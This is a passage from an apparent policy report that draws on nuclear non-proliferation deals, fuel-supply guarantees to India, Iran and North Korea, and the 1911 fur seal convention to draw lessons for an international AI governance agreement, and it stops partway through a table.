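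CIRUS ran on natural uranium, some of which absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium. If the operator of such a reactor removes the fuel early, the plutonium is well suited to bombs, but it must first be chemically separated from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. India finished a reprocessing plant next to the reactor in 1964, and many of the plant's engineers had trained in North America. In May 1974, India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS.

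India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said that it had kept its promise. This excuse was less absurd than it sounds now, because governments still hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Article V of the treaty, which India hadn't signed, promised non-nuclear members a share in the benefits. Canada had warned India that it wouldn't accept this reading, and it suspended nuclear cooperation after the test. But India had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the trained people, and it could make the fuel itself, so it was able to keep CIRUS running until 2010.

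Canada had therefore delivered nearly all the benefit in advance, and by 1974 India valued the test more than the future benefits Canada could withhold. Inspections might have alerted Canada sooner, but it still couldn't have taken the reactor back. A light-water reactor, the usual type in power stations, would have been a safer gift, because India would have had to import the enriched uranium it needs.

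### What the statistics show

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tests whether India was typical, using over 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to supply another country with nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful use. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. Training scientists or supplying a research reactor also raised the risk, though many people regard such help as harmless. Fuhrmann adds short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist.

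Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, the aid that the agency gives its members. According to Miller's summary, they found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel, were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Providing aid through an international body therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe. However, countries already interested in a bomb may ask for more of this aid, in which case the correlation would partly reflect their existing interest.

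Miller asks more narrowly whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. For every country and year from 1954 to 2000, the data record whether the country had a power reactor operating or under construction, and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. The one-year delay makes it less likely that a weapons programme was the reason for building the reactor.

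Countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17% chance a year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% for other countries. Counting reactors under construction as well reverses the order, to 0.51% for countries with a reactor and 0.20% for those without. These percentages are based on very few events. They imply about 15 starts in some 6,200 country-years, four of them in countries with a reactor operating or under construction, and only one of those four where a reactor was already operating.

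Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and are also more able to build bombs, so Miller ran nine regressions, some of which control for wealth and industry. Energy programmes were associated with fewer weapons programmes in seven of them, but none of the nine effects was distinguishable from zero. In the least favourable estimate that includes those controls, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of pursuing weapons in a given year. In the same model, industrial capacity was associated with odds about seven times as high. With so few weapons programmes to study, a moderate effect in either direction is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

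Among countries that pursued nuclear weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme got them, as did three of the eight without. This comparison depends on how North Korea is classified, since construction of a foreign-supplied power reactor began there in 2002 and stopped a year later. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50% for countries with a programme and about 29% for those without. Other scholars' lists of weapons programmes mostly show no advantage for countries with power reactors.

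Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counts nearly any form of civil nuclear help, whereas Miller leaves out research reactors and countries that signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty such countries. CIRUS, the best-known case of aid leading to a bomb, was a research reactor, so Miller's measure excludes it, although India still counts as having an energy programme because of its power reactors.

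Both could be right if knowledge and small reactors mainly add capability, while large power programmes also create dependence on foreign suppliers. Hymans (2011) disputes the first point, arguing that civil nuclear cooperation may often have hampered the growth of weapons capacity in developing countries. But for anyone designing an offer of AI technology, it seems wise to assume that sharing knowledge normally adds to the recipient's capability, as Canadian and American teaching did in India.

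### Dependence and visibility

Miller offers two reasons why power programmes might restrain a country despite the skills they bring. The first is that they are easy to watch, because a power station is large, uses foreign parts and usually comes with inspections. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated progress 51.5% of the time if the country had no energy programme and 14.8% if it had one.

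However, assessments of countries with energy programmes weren't much more accurate. Analysts erred the other way, overestimating progress in 48.1% of cases, against 15.2% for the other countries. The declassified papers may also be unrepresentative. If chips supplied under an AI agreement had the same effect, the supplier would miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms, which can also end an agreement.

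The second reason is that a country with nuclear power stations has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 produced fuel rods for light-water reactors. Eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export conditions. Since 1978, the United States has required its customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

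Taiwan is probably the best evidence that this dependence could change a decision. In the 1970s it had a secret weapons programme and imported over 80% of its energy, mostly as oil, which it hoped to replace with nuclear power. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats, and Canada also warned it would withhold power reactors unless Seoul gave up plans for a reprocessing plant. Both countries abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

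Sweden planned its nuclear energy programme in the 1940s partly to produce plutonium for bombs. By 1963 its engineers had found that light-water reactors using American enriched uranium were more economical than heavy-water reactors. Buying that fuel meant accepting American inspections and getting plutonium less suited to weapons. The United States was keeping the price of enriched uranium low to steer countries toward this choice. The low price may have done as much to encourage nuclear restraint in Sweden as Article IV did in any country.

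Miller warns that these are easy cases, since all the countries were American allies or friends. India, Pakistan and South Africa, like France before them, got the bomb while they had nuclear energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests came first. South Africa's leaders thought that giving up the bomb wouldn't end the sanctions, because they also targeted apartheid. The ability to cut off fuel therefore gave the supplier little leverage when it had other priorities or the recipient didn't expect compliance to help.

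### Why so few countries have the bomb

Advocates of nuclear exports often compare the number of countries with nuclear power stations to the number with nuclear weapons. Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) counts over 30 with power stations and nine with weapons. This shows that reactors don't inevitably lead to bombs, but not that sharing reactors prevented any, because most countries never tried to build a bomb. Miller lists 17 that pursued one between 1954 and 2009, and an inducement could have made a difference only for countries like these or those close to joining them.

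For several of the most capable countries, an American promise of protection was probably worth more than reactors. West Germany and Japan were close to nuclear-armed rivals and could have built weapons. The United States also threatened to end security support and foreign aid to Taiwan and South Korea, which Miller says played a key role alongside the threat to fuel supplies. Policy advisers still recommend promises of protection. The first proposal for preventing further spread in a task force report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) is a new agreement with allies on extended deterrence, meaning their protection by American nuclear weapons.

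Events may soon test that explanation. *Friendly Proliferation*, published in June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a renewed debate about whether the United States should permit or even help some allies to acquire nuclear weapons. If Japan or South Korea acquired them after losing confidence in American protection, while still having access to reactors and fuel, that would be strong evidence that civilian technology had never been the main thing holding them back.

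American pressure overlaps with the offer of technology, since the United States often threatened to take the technology away. It sanctioned countries seeking weapons in 29% of the years in which they had a nuclear energy programme and 8.9% of the years in which they didn't. Gavin and colleagues describe the United States and the Soviet Union as colluding to keep weapons from friends and enemies alike, because this suited both. The two superpowers controlled most of what other countries wanted, including fuel and protection.

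Inspections alone seem to have mattered less. Roberts doubts that the safeguards system can react quickly enough if a country diverts material to a weapons programme, and notes the lack of consensus on how to handle suspected violators. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely undetected. Inspections worked best as part of the wider pressure, because they gave intelligence agencies something to compare with their own information and gave governments a reason to act.

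Shared technology looks like a secondary cause of restraint. It mattered most where a country depended on continuing supplies from a government that also protected it.

### The complaint that the nuclear powers didn't pay

Non-nuclear states have said almost from the start that they didn't get what they were promised. At the first review conference, in 1975, they harshly criticised the lack of progress on disarmament under Article VI. Gheorghe's contribution to the forum recounts a conversation that September in which China's vice-premier, Ji Dengkui, cited Henry Kissinger for the view that treaties were pieces of paper anyone could tear up. China was then outside the treaty and had its own reasons to disparage it.

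The complaint still had substance. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s, when they held about 70,000 warheads. They have since shrunk to about 12,000. But in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

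Article IV caused a different quarrel. After India's test, the main exporters decided that some peaceful technology, above all enrichment and reprocessing, was too dangerous to share. In the 1970s the United States worked to stop or restrict exports of such technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which said that they wanted it for energy. Iran and Taiwan had already ratified the treaty. The restrictions made sense as a precaution, but they narrowed the benefit for members after those members had promised not to build nuclear weapons. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual conditions, so a country that had stayed out of the treaty and built the bomb could buy reactors and fuel as well.

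Despite disappointment over the promised benefits, North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal. If those benefits had been the main reason for staying, more members would probably have left. Most had other reasons to stay, including an ally's protection and the wish that their neighbours stay non-nuclear too. Suppliers also kept selling most members ordinary reactors and fuel, so the benefits never disappeared entirely.

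### What carries over to AI

Demis Hassabis has cited the IAEA as a guide for governing AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency of similar scale. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, objects that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. For nuclear weapons, that is enriched uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, which is probably not close enough, according to the commentary.

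Compute has some of the features that make control possible. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. A bigger difference is that physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a limit on chips that is safe this year may be too loose next year. Anyone who has a trained model's file can also copy it.

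The commentary makes nuclear material sound scarcer than it was, though. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills can build centrifuges to enrich uranium, and that most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected. The nuclear regime has lasted for half a century despite imperfect control over nuclear material, partly because few countries wanted the bomb badly. That may be harder to reproduce for AI, which nearly every government wants for its economy.

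To separate peaceful use from dangerous use, exporters of nuclear technology eventually settled on a rough line: they sold reactors and fuel but withheld the plants that make bomb material. The line is blurred because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations and for weapons, and most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. A similar line in AI would let other countries use models while withholding the means to train more capable ones. Supplying a data centre would cross that line, because chips that run models for hospitals can later be used to train new ones.

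By this comparison, access to a model over the internet resembles enriched fuel, and published model weights resemble the knowledge India kept after Canada left. Chips are in between, because their owner keeps them but needs replacements as they age. AI Frontiers adds that if open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, controlling a few frontier companies won't prevent most consequential uses.

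The commentary's last objection is that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. This makes violations of an AI agreement harder to define. Everyone knew what India had done in 1974, but two governments could argue for months about whether a new model had crossed a capability limit. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so restore the sharp divide, though it calls this idea ambiguous and unproven. People who want a slowdown mostly worry about that case, so the objection is weaker against them than against someone who wants to license all AI.

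Wasil and colleagues defend a more modest use of the nuclear precedent. They draw lessons from how the institutions work, including inspection, the division of votes and the use of benefits to attract members, so their argument doesn't require AI to resemble uranium. The IAEA can inspect and report but has to leave punishment to the UN Security Council and to governments. Its board has 35 seats, 13 for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 for countries elected with regional balance in mind. Copying that rule for AI would need some care, since reserving seats for the most advanced developers would reward the progress that a slowdown is supposed to limit.

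AI Frontiers prefers to start from bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are good models for making AI products safe and compatible, but they are less useful for a slowdown, because an airline can't gain a decisive advantage over its rivals by ignoring safety rules. The nuclear regime at least had to deal with countries that might gain a great deal by cheating.

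The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the closest rivals keep their nuclear weapons, and never asked the Soviet Union or China to give them up in exchange for reactors. China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, joined only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. Under an AI agreement on the same pattern, the United States and China would jointly offer technology to countries further behind. The two would also need limits that bind them both, and the treaties on American and Soviet arsenals are a closer precedent for those than Atoms for Peace.

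## Supply promises that were broken or kept, from reactor fuel to North Korea and Iran

Some suppliers have promised much more than the vague help in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, specifying the reactor, the tonnage and the number of years. A country that gives something up in return has to judge whether the fuel or money will keep coming after the supplier's next election, and in past deals it often has not.

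### Tarapur and the American law of 1978

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium that India's Tarapur power station would need until 1993, and India agreed to use only that uranium there. The American commitment was unusually firm. Other American nuclear agreements reportedly contain no guarantee of fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

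After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, which gave customers about two years to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites or lose American supplies. India accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused them elsewhere.

Deliveries were already late. Each shipment needed a licence from the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and environmental groups had objected. In a debate in India's lower house, recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Calling Attention to Matter of Urgent Public Importance* (1978), Prime Minister Morarji Desai said that 7.6 tonnes due the previous September hadn't arrived and that Tarapur had cut its output. India couldn't buy fuel elsewhere, because the United States hadn't refused to supply it and the exclusivity clause still applied. Desai said that signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have brought plenty of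 fuel at once, but that he would close the plant before he signed.

President Carter wanted to deliver the fuel, so when the commission split two to two in April 1978, he released the 7.6 tonnes by executive order, according to the American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. In May 1980 the commission declined to license another 39.7 tonnes, and Carter overrode it again. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) warned that if the United States withheld the fuel, India might say that the United States had broken the agreement and that India was therefore free to reprocess the American fuel it already had. Congress could stop the export only if both chambers voted against it. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the fuel, but the Senate let it through by 48 to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

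Even then, only one of the two shipments arrived. The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, reported this to the upper house in the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), and argued that a 1978 law couldn't alter a 1963 agreement. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief for the American side, points out that India claimed the right to use Tarapur's plutonium for any purpose after 1993, including weapons, and treats that claim as a breach that justified suspending deliveries. India seems to have had the better case on the 1980 cut-off, since the plutonium for its test came from another reactor and Congress had added the demand for inspections at all nuclear sites. But Desai admitted that the trouble began with the test.

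A substitute supplier kept the arrangement going. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over on the 1963 terms. France first tried to add conditions for the period after 1993, but ThePrint's *When President Jimmy Carter lobbied US Congress to allow sales of uranium* reports that France and India announced a deal that November. When France stopped supplying fuel in 1993, India turned to China and later to Russia. The United States protested the Russian sale, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*.

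The cut-off did not get the United States the inspections it wanted. India commissioned a reprocessing plant at Tarapur in the same month as the French deal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

When the two countries negotiated a new nuclear agreement, India asked for protection against a fuel cut-off. The text, which took effect in 2008, promised American support for a fuel reserve to cover the lifetime of India's reactors, and a joint effort with other suppliers if deliveries failed. President Bush told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding. The Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) compared the two governments' statements. Indian ministers told their parliament that the reserve would protect the reactors if cooperation ended, while American officials told Congress that the assurances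 covered only disruptions that weren't India's fault, so they would not apply to a cut-off after another Indian nuclear test. Carnegie also noted that a lifetime reserve would make a cut-off almost harmless. That is why India wanted the reserve and Congress wanted to limit it.

### Iran's share of a French plant

Iran tried to secure its fuel by investing in the supplier. Eurodif, founded in 1973, was an enrichment plant in France with partners from Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that the Shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 for the right to buy 10% of the output. In 1977 Iran also paid $180 million for future enrichment.

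The plant began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the contract, stopped paying and demanded its loan back. France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. A settlement at the end of 1991 gave Iran $1.6 billion, but by then Iran wanted the fuel. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

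Iran kept an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif by owning 40% of a holding company that owned 25% of it. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 settlement this stake gave Iran no technology and no right to any uranium, and that France was also withholding the dividends because of UN sanctions. In Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009), the plant's French owner confirmed that Iran had never received "a single gram" of enriched uranium from France.

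Iran's government cites Eurodif as proof that it has to enrich uranium itself, but leaves out that Iran cancelled first. Still, France's refusal in 1991 does support the narrower point that a minority share in a foreign plant does not guarantee supply if the host government controls exports. The grievance lasted. During 2009 talks on fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, Iran's Press TV reported that the draft deal excluded France as a supplier, according to The Hindu.

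### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

An international stockpile of reactor fuel can reduce the power of any single supplier. Former US senator Sam Nunn, who led the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), took a proposal for one to the investor Warren Buffett. NTI put the cost of opening it at $150 million. The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, and it started operating in Kazakhstan in October 2019. Governments and other donors pledged about $150 million, which Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* says should cover set-up and running costs until 2036.

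The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the material from which manufacturers make reactor fuel. That is enough for one full core of a large reactor, or three partial reloads, and the world has about 440 reactors. The IAEA sells it only to buyers that have lost their supply through exceptional circumstances and can't get fuel on the market or from another government. A buyer must also accept inspections of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any problem with those inspections. Buyers don't have to give up their own enrichment.

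No country appears to have drawn on the bank. It could still be useful as insurance, but it is hard to name a government that gave up an enrichment plant because the bank existed. The rules would also have excluded India and Iran, the two countries with the best-known complaints. India refused full inspections, and the board has spent much of the time since 2003 discussing problems with inspections in Iran.

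Russia and China also have some control over access to the stock, because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with both countries before it could move any uranium in or out. Planners of a store of AI chips in a neutral country would likewise need to consider who controls the route, as well as who controls the software and spare parts.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

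North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors arrived in 1992, they found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, from its small reactor at Yongbyon. After a crisis in which the United States considered air strikes, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October.

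| Stage | What North Korea had to do | What it would get | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 1994 | Freeze the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and the construction of two larger reactors, with IAEA monitoring | 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year after a smaller first delivery, and gradual steps toward normal relations | The freeze held until December 2002. Oil often came late, and most trade restrictions stayed until 2000 |
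| Once much of the first light-water reactor was ready | Let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made earlier | The reactor's key nuclear components | The project never got this far |
| While the first reactor neared completion | Send the spent fuel abroad | The finished reactor | The project never got this far |
| Between completion of the first and second reactors | Dismantle the frozen facilities | The second reactor, with 2003 as the target date for the project | The project never got this far |

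The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium to build the reactors for about $4.6 billion, most of it from South Korea. The United States mainly paid for oil. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress, and the administration had to ask them for the oil money every year.

Work on the site began only in 1997, and the builders didn't pour concrete for the reactors until August 2002, when the first reactor should have been nearly complete. North Korea caused part of the delay by sending a submarine with commandos into South Korean waters in 1996 and firing a rocket over Japan in 1998. Each time, its neighbours held up the project.

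In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The Americans said North Korean officials admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped its oil shipments from December. North Korea then broke the seals at Yongbyon, expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced it was leaving the treaty. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. It reprocessed the stored fuel rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

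Those who blame North Korea point out that it was buying centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan in the 1990s, while it was receiving oil. The Framework didn't mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a working enrichment plant, so the suspicion that it had an enrichment programme was right in substance, whatever the programme's size in 2002.

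Those who blame the United States say that it was years behind on the reactors and slow to lift sanctions, and that President Bush had named North Korea part of an "axis of evil". They add that stopping the oil over an enrichment programme still some years from producing a bomb gave North Korea immediate access to plutonium. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that he had been looking for a way to destroy the agreement. Both accounts can be true, since North Korea seems to have cheated before the United States became the first to openly stop complying.

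The oil was a sensible benefit in one respect, since North Korea burned it, needed more and couldn't make a bomb from it. But once deliveries ended, the only reward left was a pair of reactors that few people still expected anyone to finish. In terms of the staying condition, the future benefit had fallen to almost nothing, while North Korea still had the fuel rods and could turn them into weapons with a few months' work.

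The freeze lasted eight years. The two larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, never operated. The United States spent about $400 million on oil under the deal, and the consortium spent about $1.5 billion on a building site that it abandoned in 2006. That is cheap if the alternative was a North Korean arsenal of hundreds of weapons by 2002, though nobody can know how fast North Korea would have built weapons without the deal.

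### The 2015 deal with Iran

The agreement with Iran began with a smaller interim deal in November 2013, which both sides largely kept. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and diluted or converted the 20% uranium it already had. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in instalments over six months, some of them only after the IAEA had confirmed progress. Neither side had much to lose if the other stopped complying, and they renewed the deal until they reached a full agreement.

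The July 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States, required Iran to carry out most of its commitments before receiving the main sanctions relief. Iran removed about two-thirds of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges, sent some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. These steps lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA confirmed the steps on 16 January 2016, and the United States and the European Union lifted their nuclear-related sanctions the same day.

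Iran's oil exports roughly doubled. But other American sanctions remained, and large banks still avoided the country for fear of penalties, so Iran complained that it was getting much less than it had bargained for. The benefit itself was weak, because a government that lifts a ban on trade can't order private companies to trade.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions within six months. Inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small, brief excesses of heavy water. Iran waited a year to see whether Europe would make up its losses, but the European payment channel meant to do so completed its first transaction only in March 2020. From mid-2019 Iran broke the limits one after another, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Seed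 Daily reports that Iran had enriched to 3.5% in 2006 and to 20% before the deal.

The United States clearly stopped honoring the deal first, and Iran hadn't broken it in any serious way before then. Supporters of the US exit argue that the deal wasn't worth keeping because its main limits expired after 10 to 15 years and it didn't cover missiles or Iran's armed allies. Documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 also showed that Iran had lied about its earlier weapons research. These are arguments for a better deal. Iran says the text allowed it to stop performing if the sanctions came back. European governments accepted that Iran had a grievance but didn't accept that this justified enriching uranium to 60%.

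President Obama couldn't get a treaty through the Senate, so the deal was a political commitment. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel it "with the stroke of a pen". When talks on reviving the deal began in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, but President Biden's negotiators had no constitutional way to give one.

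The Iran nuclear deal protected the world powers much better than it protected Iran. Any of them that thought Iran was cheating could restore UN sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto, as Britain, France and Germany did in 2025. If a power broke its own commitments, Iran got no compensation, and its only real remedy was to resume the activities the deal was meant to limit.

### Iran at the end of 2026

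American strikes damaged much of Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June. Under the memorandum, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. This repeated the imbalance of the 2015 deal, because a president can end a waiver faster than Iran can re-enrich diluted uranium.

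The sides soon disagreed about the order of steps. The head of the IAEA said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The June arrangement collapsed shortly afterwards. By November, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026), Iran wanted sanctions relief and its frozen assets before it would discuss its nuclear programme, while Washington wanted nuclear concessions first. Iran still has about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to 11 weapons if enriched further.

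Qatar has since offered both governments a compromise draft. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) reports that under the draft, the United States would lift its naval blockade and release some assets, and Iran would let inspectors into the bombed sites and then reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Nuclear talks would follow. On 5 December Iran was still studying the text and the White House hadn't responded.

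RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that Kazakhstan has come up as a possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium. Iran's security chief has ruled out sending it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. His refusal is not surprising, because Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium last time and had nothing comparable to take back when sanctions returned in 2018.

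### Building a guarantee that can outlast a government

The 2013 interim deal suggests providing benefits in instalments small enough that neither side gains much by taking one and leaving. This works only if the restraint is also easy to undo. A Chinese laboratory that pauses training for a month while American laboratories do the same has lost little if the deal fails. If it has handed over its chips, it has given up something hard to recover, as Iran had after 2016, and would reasonably want a benefit that is equally hard to take back.

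Putting the promise into law helps less than one might expect. Congress overrode the Tarapur agreement even though it was binding. The Iran deal wasn't binding, and a president ended it alone. The Agreed Framework depended on money that Congress voted each year. A supplier could reduce the risk of a broken promise by paying several years' benefits into a fund abroad before the restraint begins. It could also let its own companies profit from the arrangement, so that they would lobby to keep it. Few American firms had that interest in the Iran deal, because most American sanctions on direct trade stayed in place throughout.

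A reserve has to be large enough to reassure the recipient without making it indifferent to a cut-off. Tarapur used about 19 tonnes of fuel a year, and roughly two years passed between the last American delivery and the French deal, so a reserve of 40 tonnes would have covered the gap. Covering the whole period to 1993 would have taken about 250 tonnes and left the United States with no leverage over India. For AI, the equivalent would be enough computing power to keep hospitals and businesses running while a country found another supplier, which access to a model over the internet does not provide.

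Someone also has to decide when the reserve can be used. The American assurances of 2008 covered only disruptions that weren't India's fault, and the United States would have judged that itself. Rules determine access to the IAEA's fuel bank, but where inspections are in dispute, the decision goes to a board on which the main supplier countries have seats but no veto. A country that accepted limits on its AI programme would have good reason to insist that its supplier have no more control than this over when a guarantee applies.

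## Paying for restraint in the fur seal and ozone treaties

In the nuclear deals, suppliers gave fuel, reactors or money that did not come from the recipient's restraint. Under the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911, the restraint itself produced the benefit that was shared. Four countries stopped hunting seals at sea, the herds grew, and the countries that owned the breeding islands gave the others a share of the larger catch on land.

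### Why hunting at sea wasted the herd

Fur seals spend the winter in the open Pacific and come ashore in summer to breed. Most breed on Alaska's Pribilof Islands, which the United States bought from Russia in 1867. One male can mate with about 30 females, so hunters on land can kill most of the young males without reducing the number of births. From 1870 to 1889, the company that leased the islands took about 100,000 skins in most years.

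Hunters at sea can't tell males from females. According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Fur Seals Convention* (1912), females supplied 50 to 85% of the skins taken at sea. Many were pregnant and had left a pup on shore, which starved, so taking one skin could kill three seals. Other seals sank before hunters could reach them. The sea catch peaked at about 62,000 skins in 1894 and fell to roughly 12,700 by 1911, when the land catch was 12,006. The committee blamed the American-era decline on the sea hunters, though later biologists suspected that the harvest on the islands had also been too large.

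The United States first tried force, seizing Canadian schooners in the Bering Sea. In 1893 an arbitration tribunal in Paris ruled that it had no right to do so, and set a closed season and a 60-mile protected zone around the islands. That helped little, because the seals usually swam three times as far to feed. In 1897 Congress banned Americans from hunting at sea, partly to show good faith to Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations. The ban was a unilateral pause much like the one Irving defends for AI companies. Britain and Japan agreed to stop only 14 years later, once they were offered payment. Japanese ships, which the Paris rules didn't bind, had begun hunting the American herd in 1901. By 1911 at least 30 Japanese ships were hunting it, and no Canadian schooners were known to be still doing so.

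### Fifteen per cent of the skins

Britain wanted cash for the Canadian sealers. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, mentions reports that negotiators in 1898 had discussed a payment of at least half a million dollars. The United States objected to paying people to abandon a business that no longer made money and was destroying its own supply. It was willing to share the land harvest, but it wanted to be free to stop killing seals on land while the herd recovered. Canada's share would be worth nothing during such a halt, so the two sides settled on an advance against future skins.

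By then a deal with Canada alone would have been useless, because the Japanese would have kept hunting seals. Japan also expected to get whatever Canada got. The Anglo-American treaty of February 1911 was therefore to take effect only if Japan and Russia joined a wider agreement, which all four governments signed that July.

Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, the United States and Russia each gave 15% of their land harvest to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan had a small herd on Robben Island and gave 10% of its harvest there to each of the other three. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, and would recover the money by keeping some of the skins it owed them.

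Several clauses dealt with the risk that the country owing a share would withhold it. Canada and Japan would each get at least 1,000 American skins a year, even if that exceeded the 15% share. If the United States banned the harvest, it owed each of them $10,000 a year, which it could later take back in skins with 4% interest. It could stop the harvest without paying only if the herd fell below 100,000. Russia and Japan could suspend their harvests freely for five years, but after that they generally had to kill at least 5% of their seals annually so that there would be skins to share.

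Congress tested these clauses almost at once by suspending commercial killing on the islands until 1917, although Frederic Lucas of the American Museum of Natural History had warned that a 15-year suspension would look like an attempt to evade the treaty. Britain and Japan still received their $10,000 a year. If they had been promised "a fair share" instead of a fixed sum, they would have had no remedy if they were paid nothing, much like the non-nuclear states under Article IV.

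The convention also made cheating hard. Any member's navy could seize a sealing ship, though the ship's own country would try the crew. Members closed their ports to sea hunters and refused to import skins without an official mark showing that they came from a lawful land harvest.

### Why each party gained

The committee's report includes a Bureau of Fisheries projection that the Pribilofs could yield 262,000 skins over the treaty's first 15 years, at $35 each. The sea catch had been falling by about 9% a year since 1894. If that decline had continued, Japan would have taken roughly 97,000 skins from the American herd over the same 15 years.

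| Party | Without the treaty | With the treaty |
|---|---|---|
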